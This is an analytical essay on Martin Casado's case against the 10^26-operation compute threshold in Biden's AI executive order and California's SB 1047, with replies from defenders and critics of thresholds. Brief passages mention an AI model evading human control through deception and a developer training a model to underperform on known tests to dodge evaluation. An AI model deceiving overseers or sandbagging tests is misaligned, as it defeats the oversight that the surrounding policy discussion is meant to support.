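# Martin Casado's case against compute thresholds in Biden's AI executive order

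## The 10^26 reporting rule and Casado's part in the debate

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on artificial intelligence, on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. It required companies to tell the US government about AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is one arithmetic step by a computer. The total number of operations used to train a model is its training compute, and a compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a legal duty applies. Martin Casado, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), became a prominent opponent of such thresholds. He argues that the compute used to train a model does not indicate how dangerous the model is. California legislators used the same figure in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024,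 and Casado made most of his comments about the figure while opposing that bill.

### What the order required

The rule concerned "dual-use foundation models". Section 3(k) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), defined this as a model that had at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), learned from broad data, generally without human labelling, and worked across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still counted if it had safeguards against misuse.

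That definition contains no compute figure. The figure comes from section 4.2(b), in which Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions that would bring a model under the reporting duty. Until the Secretary did so, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. So 10^26 was a placeholder, and officials treated it as one. In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, asked the public whether the cutoff was a useful long-term measure of risk for models whose trained parameters anyone can download. It also noted that the Secretary could change the number.

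A company above the threshold, or planning to cross it, had to keep the government informed about its training activities and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how it guarded them, and to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance existed, a company had to report only the relevant tests it had run, such as those on biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

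The legal basis for the reporting rule was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Biden used it here to make developers report information. Section 4.2 did not require them to get permission before training or releasing a model, and it attached no consequence to a bad test result. Reporting still placed some burden on developers. In September 2024 Commerce proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised that rule when the order was revoked.

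### How much is 10^26 operations?

Engineers estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words), then multiplying the result by 6. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the training algorithm works out how to adjust that parameter.

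Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

or a little under two fifths of the trigger. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with a model of that size. A commenter in the forum thread *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* did the same sum for an imaginary model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens. It came to 9 × 10^25, still just short.

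In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, published in March 2024, Jack Clark estimated that 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million at 2024 prices. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic, which could expect to fall under the rule. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips with a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, of which a well-run training job gets 40%, rented at $2 per chip per hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost about $69 million. Clark multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and failed runs, which gave $104 million. For the older A100 chip, he got $119 million before any such allowance. He thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run by then.

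The estimate depends heavily on chip prices and on how efficiently a developer uses the chips, both of which change quickly, but it is good enough to show whom the rule was aimed at. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, so by the same arithmetic it would cost roughly $100,000 to reach, which many university laboratories could afford.

The 10^26 threshold for models counts the total operations in a training run. The abbreviation "FLOPs" (floating-point operations) can be confusing because people also use it for operations per second, and the order used both measures. Its separate threshold for computing clusters was based on speed. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, housed in one data centre with fast networking, had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster of exactly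 that capacity, running at full speed, would need 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. At Clark's figure of 40% of capacity, it would need about a month.

In the Q&A *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interviewer from Casado's firm, a16z, describes the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". Anjney Midha, then also a general partner at the firm, correctly answers that it refers to the total number of operations used to train a model. The interviewer then claims that the bill's parameters would have made the Apple Macintosh G4, a 1990s desktop computer, a national security threat, and Midha calls this a great historical example. The example is wrong because the G4 ran at about a billion operations per second and would have needed about three billion years to reach 10^26. The old story about the G4 concerns export controls, which did measure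 speed. These mistakes are not Casado's, and Midha makes a better point in the same interview, that more efficient algorithms will let smaller training runs match today's large ones.

### Casado's background and interest

Casado came to the subject as an engineer of large computer systems. In *Why America Must Lead in AI Investment with Senator Todd Young* (Casado, 2024), a conversation published by a16z, he recalls working on government-funded supercomputers as an undergraduate in Flagstaff, Arizona, and then in the weapons programme at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He went on to a doctorate in computer science at Stanford, where he worked on networking and helped create a cybersecurity policy course that he taught with the former defence secretary William Perry. His research led to Nicira, a company that moved the control of networks from hardware into software. VMware bought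 it in 2012 for more than a billion dollars. At a16z he runs the infrastructure fund, which invests in the technical layers beneath consumer products, including AI models.

That work gives him a direct stake in where a threshold sits. In June 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *AI Safety Regulations*, he said that a16z probably had the largest portfolio of AI companies. Two months later he was a guest on Sriram Krishnan's *SB 1047 passes the CA house*, a podcast whose co-host was then his colleague at a16z. There he gave what he called his "fairly biased view", saying that he personally worked with a number of private companies that would be doing $100 million training runs. By Clark's estimate, the federal reporting duty began at about that cost.

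Casado was even more open about his interest in the debate at a Fortune conference in December 2024. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" he said, according to Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*. He added that someone in his position should have a voice in the debate but should not lead it, as he had ended up doing over SB 1047. Anyone can check an argument about whether compute tracks danger, so his interest is no reason to dismiss it. His claims about how heavily a rule would burden start-ups need more care, because the companies he funds hold much of the evidence.

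### From the letter to the revocation

The first response came within days, on 3 November 2023, when a16z published a letter to Biden. Its signatories included Casado, Replit's chief executive Amjad Masad, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify. The engineer Colin McNamara, who also signed, writes in *Open Source AI* (2023) that the letter objected to the order's "broad definitions" as a threat to open-source AI, and with it American innovation and security. In his summary, he does not mention 10^26 or compute as a measure of risk.

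The objection to the definition's breadth differs from the objection to the number, and the two are somewhat in tension. The definition in section 3(k), read alone, might cover many models with tens of billions of parameters, because it depends heavily on what a model "could be easily modified" to do. But the interim threshold exempted nearly all of them from reporting. A start-up that released a general-purpose model at a tenth of the threshold did not have to report it to the government. The signatories' worry makes more sense as one about the future, because the Secretary of Commerce could change the technical conditions at any time.

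The letter also made a false claim about how well AI models are understood. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the companion website to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the letter as saying that safety advocates often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but that recent advances had "resolved this issue". Neel Nanda, who leads the team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of models, replied that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false. Casado later conceded that it was false.

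In a story carried that week by the Maine newspaper Press Herald, Casado said that having to report to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, and that the order could hurt the open-source community. He also said that Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders were calling for regulation, did not speak for most of the people who had built the field.

A month later, on 6 December 2023, he took part in one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, round tables without cameras that Senator Chuck Schumer organised with three colleagues. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, Casado (2023) warned against "doomerism", restrictions on open-source AI, and losing ground to China. He repeated the black-box claim, this time under his own name. He named neither the executive order nor any compute threshold, and brought up computing power only as something academic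 researchers lack, as part of his case for open models. He most directly attacked "AI licensing", which the order did not impose.

The threshold again did not come up in Casado's conversation with Young, which a16z published in March 2024. Casado complained there of a "doctrine shift." He felt that the United States used to invest in powerful new technologies, but that its first response now was to fear them.

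Casado made his explicit case against the number in the summer of 2024, while SB 1047 was moving through the California legislature. When Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, brought up the 10^26 threshold in an episode released on 28 June, Casado answered that "there's no correlation between danger and compute". In August he told Sriram Krishnan that SB 1047 had "sort of mimicked" Biden's order, and he called the threshold "this silly flop number 10 to the 26". He also said that the industry had caught up with that number within a year and a half. That can't be right, because the order was then only ten months old.

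In *a16z partner Martin Casado*, a commentary for Fortune on December 14, Casado (2024) again left out the number, and he did not mention the order or any other threshold. The closest he came was a warning that attempts to "regulate math" had always failed. He asked policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, roughly the new danger that AI adds to what existing computer systems already pose. He also allowed that export restrictions on computer chips had probably done the United States some good, so he did not oppose every policy that works through computing power.

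Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Three days later he issued a replacement, Executive Order 14179, titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". Platformer reports that the new order effectively ended safety testing requirements, though section 4.2 of Biden's order had required companies to report test results rather than conduct tests. The replacement was still the reference point for federal policy in December 2025, when Trump cited it in the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

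Casado told Labenz in 2024 that he would be very happy never to say a word about the fight again once it was over. He returned to the subject in August 2025 in *The State of American AI Policy*, a podcast conversation among a16z colleagues (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025). The episode's published description sums up the earlier period as one of "executive orders that chilled innovation".

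## Casado's argument that compute does not measure danger

Casado made his case against the 10^26 threshold in several places, most fully in the two podcast interviews of summer 2024. The June interview covered AI in general and mentioned SB 1047 only in passing. The August interview was about the bill, which covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. He therefore often attacked the dollar figure there rather than the operation count, and some of what he said about the bill does not apply to Biden's order. He also had objections that would stand even if compute measured danger perfectly. He thought that a fixed number goes out of date, that software law has long dealt with how software is used, that nobody had shown AI to pose a new kind of risk, and that the rules would cost small developers and academics too much.

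### Is there a link between compute and danger?

Discussing SB 1047 on Sriram Krishnan's podcast, Casado said that he could probably spend a million dollars training a model on classified information to do something very dangerous, and a hundred million training one that was harmless. On this view, what a model can do depends on its data and on what its developer wants from it, and a count of operations measures neither. He called safety and compute "orthogonal axes" and said there wasn't a shred of evidence connecting them. Two months earlier, he had made the same point about compute thresholds in general to Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution, adding that the industry had never put compute limits on databases.

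At Clark's prices, a million dollars buys about 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the order's main threshold, so that threshold would not have covered the dangerous model and might have covered the harmless one. But the order also had a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. If Casado's classified data were the genomes of dangerous viruses, his model would have used about ten times that much compute. The officials who drafted the order evidently agreed with him that a small specialised model could be dangerous. SB 1047 had no such lower threshold, so his example is a stronger objection to the bill.

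Two imagined models, a dangerous small one and a harmless large one, are enough to show that compute doesn't settle how dangerous a model is. They can't establish Casado's claim of "no correlation", which is about all the models that people actually train. Height helps in basketball, for example, even though some short people play better than some tall people. His case is stronger as an argument about the burden of proof. Legislators who want to attach duties to a compute threshold should first show that the threshold tracks the harm, and Casado thinks nobody has.

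Casado made a stronger claim to Krishnan, who had suggested that the largest models are the most sophisticated, so it makes sense to be cautious with them. Krishnan gave a new neurotoxin as an example of what might go wrong. Casado replied that large general models can't invent such things because they average over their training data. He had told Labenz, in more technical terms, that a language model does "kernel smoothing", a statistical method that estimates an answer by averaging nearby data points, with the closest weighted most. He said it therefore produces the typical response.

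He also told Krishnan about an earlier claim that an AI system had invented a novel neurotoxin. Vijay Pande, a colleague at a16z and a Stanford professor, looked at the components and found that they were all already highly toxic. Pande compared this to designing an aeroplane that doesn't work, which nobody needs AI to do. Casado said that a much smaller project with sensitive data and a single purpose, like the protein-structure system AlphaFold, could certainly create novel weapons. A compute threshold would then burden the safer project and leave the more dangerous one alone. He described the link between size and risk as "almost like a negative relationship".

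Within a few minutes, Casado claimed both that a model's size is unrelated to its risk and that smaller models are riskier. The first claim would make compute useless to a regulator, while the second would make it informative and mean that the regulator should look hardest at small models. The two claims can be reconciled if the second applies only to novel weapons. But then his small model is dangerous mainly because it is specialised, not because it is small. His argument gives no reason to think that a general model gets safer as its developer adds compute.

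The premise about averaging was already doubtful in 2024. Casado said on the podcast that emergent reasoning in language models had largely been debunked. When Krishnan objected that this was far from settled, Casado weakened his claim, saying that there wasn't strong evidence for it. Developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that work rather than answers typical of its data, so "averaging" is a poor description of the models of 2026. A model also doesn't have to invent anything to be dangerous under the order's definition. One of the dangers in section 3(k) was making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons, and a clear explanation of a known method could do that.

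Casado accepts that more compute makes models more capable, but he told Labenz that developers need roughly ten times as much for each similar improvement. He added that people who talk about scaling laws (the regular relationship between a model's size, data and compute and its performance) tend to understate how hard that is. His disagreement with supporters of thresholds therefore seems to be about whether more capable models are more dangerous. He sees a more capable general model as a more useful tool but not a greater threat. But if a model that is better at chemistry and programming is also more useful to an attacker, then compute and danger are related, though perhaps loosely.

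### A fixed number goes out of date

Casado said the industry had caught up with the order's 10^26 threshold within a year and a half, and that even small companies got there very quickly. His timing was wrong, but the worry behind it is reasonable. People are bad at judging how fast technology moves, so a threshold meant for a few giant companies may soon apply to ordinary firms.

Casado also raised the more practical question of whether SB 1047's $100 million threshold applied to one training run or several. He imagined a company that had worked on one model for five years, raised $130 million and spent 80% of it on chips. That is $104 million, just over the threshold, even if no single run came close to it. He called this a pretty modest start-up, at about its third major round of venture funding. Biden's order set its threshold in operations, so chip prices did not affect it, but its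 text also did not specify whether to add up successive rounds of training.

Krishnan pointed out that legislators could raise the figure to $200 million or $300 million. Casado didn't dispute this but turned to his million-dollar model. This was fair, because raising the figure wouldn't make it measure danger. But better drafting could fix his complaint that the figure would become outdated, and the order already let the Secretary of Commerce change its threshold.

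A more damaging version of the argument follows from what Casado told Labenz about competition. If the leading company has to spend ten times as much for each further gain, rivals with the same budget will close most of the gap. They can also train on the outputs of the leader's model, which Casado loosely calls distillation. Abilities that first appear in models above a threshold would then soon appear in models below it. Casado was explaining why he expected a fragmented market and did not apply the point to thresholds, though Midha did apply the point about more efficient algorithms to them. Legislators would face an awkward choice, because raising the threshold over time would spare start-ups but also leave more of the abilities that worried the drafters below it.

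### The precedent of the internet

Casado told both hosts that the United States had faced a harder version of this problem with the internet, when there were two good reasons to think existing policy inadequate. The first was what he calls asymmetry. Under nuclear deterrence both sides were vulnerable, but with networked computers the country that relied on them most had the most to lose. The second was that new kinds of attack had already happened. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers. Even so, he said, after years of discussion policymakers chose to regulate applications and industries and left the underlying computer science alone. Prosecutors convicted the worm's author under a law against computer misuse, which fits Casado's account.

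Casado argued that if policymakers managed with rules on use in that case, they can do the same with AI. In his view, AI had neither changed the country's strategic position nor led to a real attack of a new type. He added that SB 1047 revived an idea that had already failed, because limits on computing power in the late 1990s were "laughably bad" and more or less disappeared.

Labenz thought AI differed in one important way, because developers train models rather than engineer them and often don't know what a model will be able to do even when they release it. Casado answered that the builders of the internet were no better able to predict how it would behave. The designers of TCP, the protocol that governs how computers send each other data, worried that machines would all detect a problem, back off and then resume sending at the same moment, perhaps bringing down the whole network. Nobody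 could prove this would not happen, and engineers developed ways to manage such systems as they went along.

This usefully counters the idea that unpredictability is unique to AI, though it rests on one technology that, in Casado's view, turned out well. He also reminded Labenz that cars, aeroplanes and medical devices contain a lot of software and come under strict rules. That fits with regulating use, because the regulator approves the aeroplane and not the programming language. But it means regulating use can involve heavy testing before anyone gets hurt.

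The precedent counts more against SB 1047 than against the order. According to Brice, Casado called the bill the worst of the hundreds of AI proposals then circulating because it made developers liable. He said this broke with "30 to 40 years of policy", though he allowed that it might be worth doing with AI. The order created no such liability, and asking a handful of companies for reports is a smaller departure from how governments have treated software.

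### Two meanings of marginal risk

Casado (2024) argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, a16z's reprint of the Fortune article, that governments should depart from precedent only once they understand the marginal risks AI poses. He defined marginal risk as a kind of danger that did not exist before a technology arrived and that calls for "a paradigmatic shift in policy".

Researchers in AI policy usually define marginal risk less strictly, as the additional risk that AI poses compared with existing technologies, such as search engines. That risk can be small or large, and it can consist entirely of an increase in a familiar harm. Casado's definition requires a different kind of risk, and it builds in his policy conclusion. If a risk counts as marginal only when it requires a paradigm shift, then "no marginal risk, no paradigm shift" is true by definition.

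A story Casado told Labenz shows why the definition of marginal risk matters. While Casado was in Japan, someone phoned his parents pretending to be him and saying he was in prison, and his father was about to leave the house with $10,000. Casado posted about the call as a deepfake. The police then told him that they knew the gang and that the caller was a person muffling his own voice. Casado concluded that people credit AI with powers criminals already have, and that AI would not be a paradigm shift even if it could do the same thing. Under the usual definition, a researcher would still want to know how many more parents would get such calls, and how many more would pay, if software made the calls easier to make. A large increase would be a large marginal risk under that definition, but might be none under Casado's.

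Casado doesn't keep to the strict version, though. Later in the same article he writes of AI's marginal risks "relative to existing computer systems", which is close to the usual sense, and his evidence is about how much harm AI has done. He writes that many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much more powerful models had been in use for years with little effect on security threats. He also says he had seen no meaningful example of deepfakes skewing the 2024 presidential election.

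Casado is also inconsistent about how much anyone knows. Sometimes he cites Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and says that marginal risk is an open research question. At other times he says there is no sign of any new risk. That the question is open is a good reason to fund research, and arguably to ask developers for their test results, as the order did, but it doesn't support the claim that there is no sign of new risk. According to Brice, Song co-wrote a policy proposal calling for greater transparency about how AI is designed and developed, which is close to a reporting duty.

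Casado told Labenz what would change his mind. He said that, having worked on nuclear weapons, he would support action against any single mechanism with massive destructive power, and he could imagine one in biology, where things replicate exponentially. He saw no evidence that computer systems behave this way, and he thought studies were evidence against AI recursively improving itself. He wanted a demonstration of the danger before the government acted.

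### Costs to open models, start-ups and academics

Casado's argument about cost is mostly about SB 1047. He told Krishnan that if the bill were already law, one could argue that Meta would stop releasing open-weight models, because its training runs cost more than $100 million and nobody could tell what the liability provisions meant. He said Meta had already held models back in the European Union because of similar legislation. Start-ups, academics and researchers build on these releases, so they would suffer even if the bill never applied to them directly.

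The indirect route matters because, by Casado's own account, the bill applied to people who adapted an open model only if they spent more than $10 million on it. But he overlooked the bill's other condition, that a model be trained with more than 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, was well short of that, so it fell outside the bill however much it cost, though his fear makes sense for a successor several times larger.

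He also worried that liability would hurt smaller companies. Anthropic had proposed changes to the bill that, as he described them, asked developers to make their best effort on safety. Courts would have to decide what that meant, and they would probably base the standard on the company that spent the most, which was Anthropic. Smaller developers would then face a standard they couldn't afford to meet. He told Labenz that companies should do whatever they want, and he didn't object to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google adopting their own safety policies, but he opposed regulators imposing such policies on everyone else.

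Casado's rule of thumb was that the maker of a general system should not be liable for its misuse unless the maker deliberately trained it for malicious ends. Labenz had tested an early version of GPT-4 and found that it could carry out convincing spear phishing, in which an attacker tricks a particular person into giving up information. Labenz asked whether Meta should bear any responsibility if an open model did this. Casado compared such a model to Nmap and Metasploit, tools that find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. He said that both criminals and defenders used these tools, and that the authorities went after the criminals.

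Labenz then asked whether companies that sell agents which phone people and hold whole conversations by themselves should have to make them refuse plainly criminal requests. Casado first asked why the telephone company shouldn't be responsible too, but when Labenz pressed the point he agreed that it was "totally fair". So he accepts some duties for companies that sell AI services, as long as those duties don't fall on the maker of a general model.

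Little of this applies to the order, which imposed no liability for harm. The objections that still apply are the burden of reporting on the few start-ups that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the possibility that the government would later ask for more.

### What Casado would do instead

When Krishnan's co-host, Aarthi Ramamurthy, asked how he would frame a regulation, Casado said he would fund a lot of research on marginal risk and make sure AI complied with the existing rules for software. If he worried that the research would not arrive in time, he would start regulating particular applications. He mentioned deepfakes, which he thought could have political and social consequences, and child sexual abuse material, where he wanted any use of AI to be totally illegal. He also thought it worth checking whether models could reveal people's personal data, since privacy law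 might need extending. He said that none of these problems depends on scale and that making a deepfake doesn't take an enormous model.

The proposal is sensible for these harms, and a compute threshold would do almost nothing about them. It is less clear how the proposal would deal with Casado's own best example, a million-dollar model built in secret from classified data, because that model has no public application to regulate. The 10^26 rule would not have covered that model either. Casado told Labenz that building a model on purpose for something illegal would be "bad", and laws on classified information would presumably apply too, but these would mostly work after someone had discovered the project.

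### What he has said since 2024

Casado still argues from precedent and marginal risk, but with less emphasis on compute. The published description of the August 2025 podcast by Casado and colleagues advertises a discussion of what marginal risk "really means" and says that people had wrongly equated open-source AI with nuclear risk. It doesn't mention compute thresholds. At the start of the video version, a16z's *The Current Reality of American AI Policy* (2025), a speaker says that the country needs a very good reason to depart from a posture it developed over 40 years.

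The fullest recent statement is a16z's January 2026 podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, in which Casado appeared with the firm's chief legal officer, Jai Ramaswamy, and its head of AI policy, Matt Perault. Ramaswamy brought up the Biden order, calling it an eye-opener for the firm, partly because it pointed towards regulating "fundamental math and computing power". Perault later asked why rules based on operation counts mattered to small companies, and Casado answered by talking about uncertainty. He neither repeated nor withdrew his claim that compute and danger are unrelated.

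He did sound more open to rules on development. He said governments might want to regulate how people build AI systems, but they would first have to understand how the risks differ from those of existing computers. If someone showed that a particular method of development was damaging, he thought it would make sense to forbid it. He had said something similar to Labenz about destructive mechanisms, so his tone may have changed more than his view. He also argued that rules on development create loopholes, because legislators have to describe the system they are regulating and no definition of AI has lasted. A compute threshold largely avoids that difficulty, since operations can still be counted when the design of models changes.

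His argument about the harm from regulation has changed more. In 2024 he warned about what a bill might do. By 2026 he was saying that regulatory uncertainty, more than any particular rule, had already done harm. He said that in the previous two weeks an investor had withdrawn an offer to a start-up because of the regulatory environment, and that this would probably kill the company. He also estimated that 80% of the start-ups that pitched to him using an open model were using a Chinese one, and attributed this partly to American companies' fear of regulation and copyright suits. He granted that it would be wrong to blame regulation alone. These are an investor's impressions of the companies he meets, and they don't separate the effect of a compute threshold, which the federal government had by then dropped, from the effects of hundreds of state bills and the lawsuits.

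Casado's colleagues have published positions similar to his but distinct from it. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) makes much the same case from precedent. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) argues that steep compliance costs would hurt start-ups and that thresholds should depend on revenue. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford to comply with a rule, but it is no better than compute as a sign of what a model can do. The proposal therefore addresses Casado's worry about cost but not his worry about measuring danger.

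Casado's view of scaling may have changed too. In August 2024 he told Krishnan that models seemed to be slowing down and that progress would level off, as he said it always does in computing. In Latent Space's early 2026 interview *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*, he said that a model company with ten or twenty people can raise money and release a better model within a year, whereas older software companies had to wait for their engineers to catch up. He was discussing investment and drew no conclusion about regulation. But if companies can now buy capability so directly, with much of the money going to compute, his case against thresholds depends even more on the claim that greater capability does not make a model more dangerous.

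## How defenders and fellow critics of thresholds responded

Few people answered Casado by name. The main published reply to him is a 2025 paper about his demand for evidence. Neel Nanda rebutted the "black box" claim, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, replied to Casado's firm. Nearly all the other responses are about thresholds in general. Supporters of Biden's order were defending its threshold in the autumn of 2023, months before Casado attacked the number, and the researchers who wrote the fullest defence were answering a different critic. They accept much of what Casado says, which is partly why their arguments are still relevant to his.

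### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, is the fullest defence of thresholds. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who uses more compute generally gets a model with a lower loss, meaning that it makes smaller errors when it predicts text. Such a model tends to do better at practical tasks, including some that are useful to attackers, such as finding flaws in software. People will also rely more heavily on a more capable model, so its failures matter more.

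Training compute is only loosely related to a model's abilities, because some abilities improve in jumps and a few get worse for a while as models grow. The harm an ability causes also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well others defend against them. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

Defenders would still use compute thresholds, mainly because of timing. A developer can calculate a model's training compute from its planned size and data before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Tests for dangerous abilities give a regulator more information, but they can't be run until there is a model to test. Researchers also disagree about which tests to use, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A company might even train its model to do badly on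 a known test, whereas cutting compute to stay under a threshold usually results in a worse model.

Heim and Koessler would use compute only to pick out models for a closer look, and then use tests to decide what precautions those models need. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of first checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then carrying out a full ecological risk assessment. They think cruder measures should generally carry lighter duties, and that most AI law, including rules on discrimination, copyright and crime, shouldn't depend on compute at all.

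*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, takes the same position, with more emphasis on unexpected capabilities. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, but larger ones suddenly could. Some researchers think such jumps come from the way tests are scored. But if developers can't tell what a larger model will be able to do, legislators can't list its dangerous uses in advance. The economist Samuel Hammond made this point when Biden issued the order. He called the threshold "the light-touch approach" because it singled out a few laboratories for special oversight.

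### Casado's two models

Casado's harmless $100 million model is a false positive for this filter. If it used more than 10^26 operations, its developer would have to send the government a report that turned out to be unnecessary. Even a $500,000 report would add only half a percent to the cost of training. His dangerous million-dollar model is a false negative, so the government would need another rule to catch it, such as the order's lower threshold for biological models, the laws against making weapons, or customer checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

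Defenders of thresholds accept that some small models can be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers redirected to search for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted would be at least as deadly. This may be the source of the neurotoxin story Casado told Krishnan.

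A lower threshold might not solve the problem. Heim and Koessler are unsure whether one makes sense for specialised biological tools, which need roughly a hundredth as much compute as general models and depend more on data quality. A threshold low enough to cover these tools would also cover many laboratories. Casado and his opponents therefore hold fairly similar views on small specialised models.

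The filter argument answers Casado's two-model counterexample, since a filter can be useful even if it makes both kinds of mistake. But it doesn't show how often a threshold of 10^26 makes them, so it doesn't settle his "no correlation" claim.

Casado's complaint about cost also still partly holds, because wrongly covering a harmless model imposes little burden only if the duties are light. The order required reports. SB 1047 would have required safety evaluations, outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and developers who failed to comply could have been sued. Heim and Koessler think that a threshold can justify requiring an evaluation, but by their own rule the heavier duties needed a better measure than compute.

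### Should the number go up or down?

Casado worried that technical progress would push ordinary companies over the 10^26-operation threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI writer who collected and answered early reactions to the order, argued that a government concerned about danger might instead have to lower the threshold as algorithms and data improve, because the same amount of compute will produce a more capable and therefore more dangerous model.

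Both worries are well founded. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model three years later with a sixteenth of the compute, or about 6 × 10^24 operations. Heim and Koessler report that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. If both trends hold for three years, the cost of training an equally capable model would fall from roughly $70 million, Clark's figure for a run without failures, to about $1.6 million. Casado's dangerous million-dollar model was specialised, but on these trends a general model with the abilities that worried the order's drafters would soon cost little more.

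Heim and Koessler acknowledge that a lower threshold would cover start-ups and universities. They add that a given capability may become less dangerous over time, as defenders adopt AI and regulators learn that models of a certain size are harmless. The threshold therefore needs to fall no faster than algorithms improve, and regulators might even have good reason to raise it. Cheaper chips are a separate matter, because they let more people build a 10^26 model without making it any riskier.

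### Regulating uses instead

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of machine learning, reached the same conclusion as Casado in 2023, but his reasons were more practical and didn't depend on compute being unrelated to danger. He thought that the government should regulate AI "at the application layer" and that reporting requirements based on compute were a mistake. Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch, he said, so small companies without compliance departments would eventually reach the threshold. He added that reporting requirements tend to grow, though he acknowledged that the order wasn't yet stifling start-ups.

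Jim Fan, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, came closer to Casado's argument. He described a weapon built from an object-detection model, a classifier trained to guess people's ethnicity, and a gun mounted on a robot dog. The models would need fewer than 100 million parameters and a tiny fraction of the compute of a large language model. Fan concluded that a compute rule could burden open-source developers and still fail to cover such a weapon. But he thought parts of the order, such as its red-teaming guidelines, were well intentioned.

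Mowshowitz responded to the general case for regulating applications rather than to Casado's version of it. He argued that once a sufficiently capable model is public, people will use it for everything it can do, regardless of the law. To enforce rules on use, he argued, the government would have to monitor what everyone asks such models to do, which is far more intrusive than monitoring a few enormous training runs. He also pointed out that most of the order already dealt with applications.

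The point about surveillance applies well to open-weight models, which people can run on their own machines. It applies less well to models available only through a company's servers, because the company can already look for abuse. Casado accepted some duties of that kind when Labenz pressed him. Mowshowitz's reply also doesn't address the robot dog, which a compute threshold would miss but a law on weapons would at least forbid.

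Mowshowitz also gave some grounds for Ng's suspicion that the requirements would grow. He thought a developer with an obviously safe model could satisfy the reporting rule in a few lines. But he called the slippery slope the correct reason to worry about the order, and he said openly that the order laid some of the groundwork for regulating computing power. He was one of the supporters who hoped for much more than reports, and he wanted computing power regulated because he feared that advanced AI could kill everyone.

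### Hooker's technical objections

The most detailed technical criticism came from Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she concluded that thresholds as governments had designed them were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She disagreed with Casado's view that scale and danger are unrelated, citing research showing that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak memorised private data. But she argued that these problems appear far below 10^25 operations, and that no government had explained why a new kind of danger should begin at 10^26.

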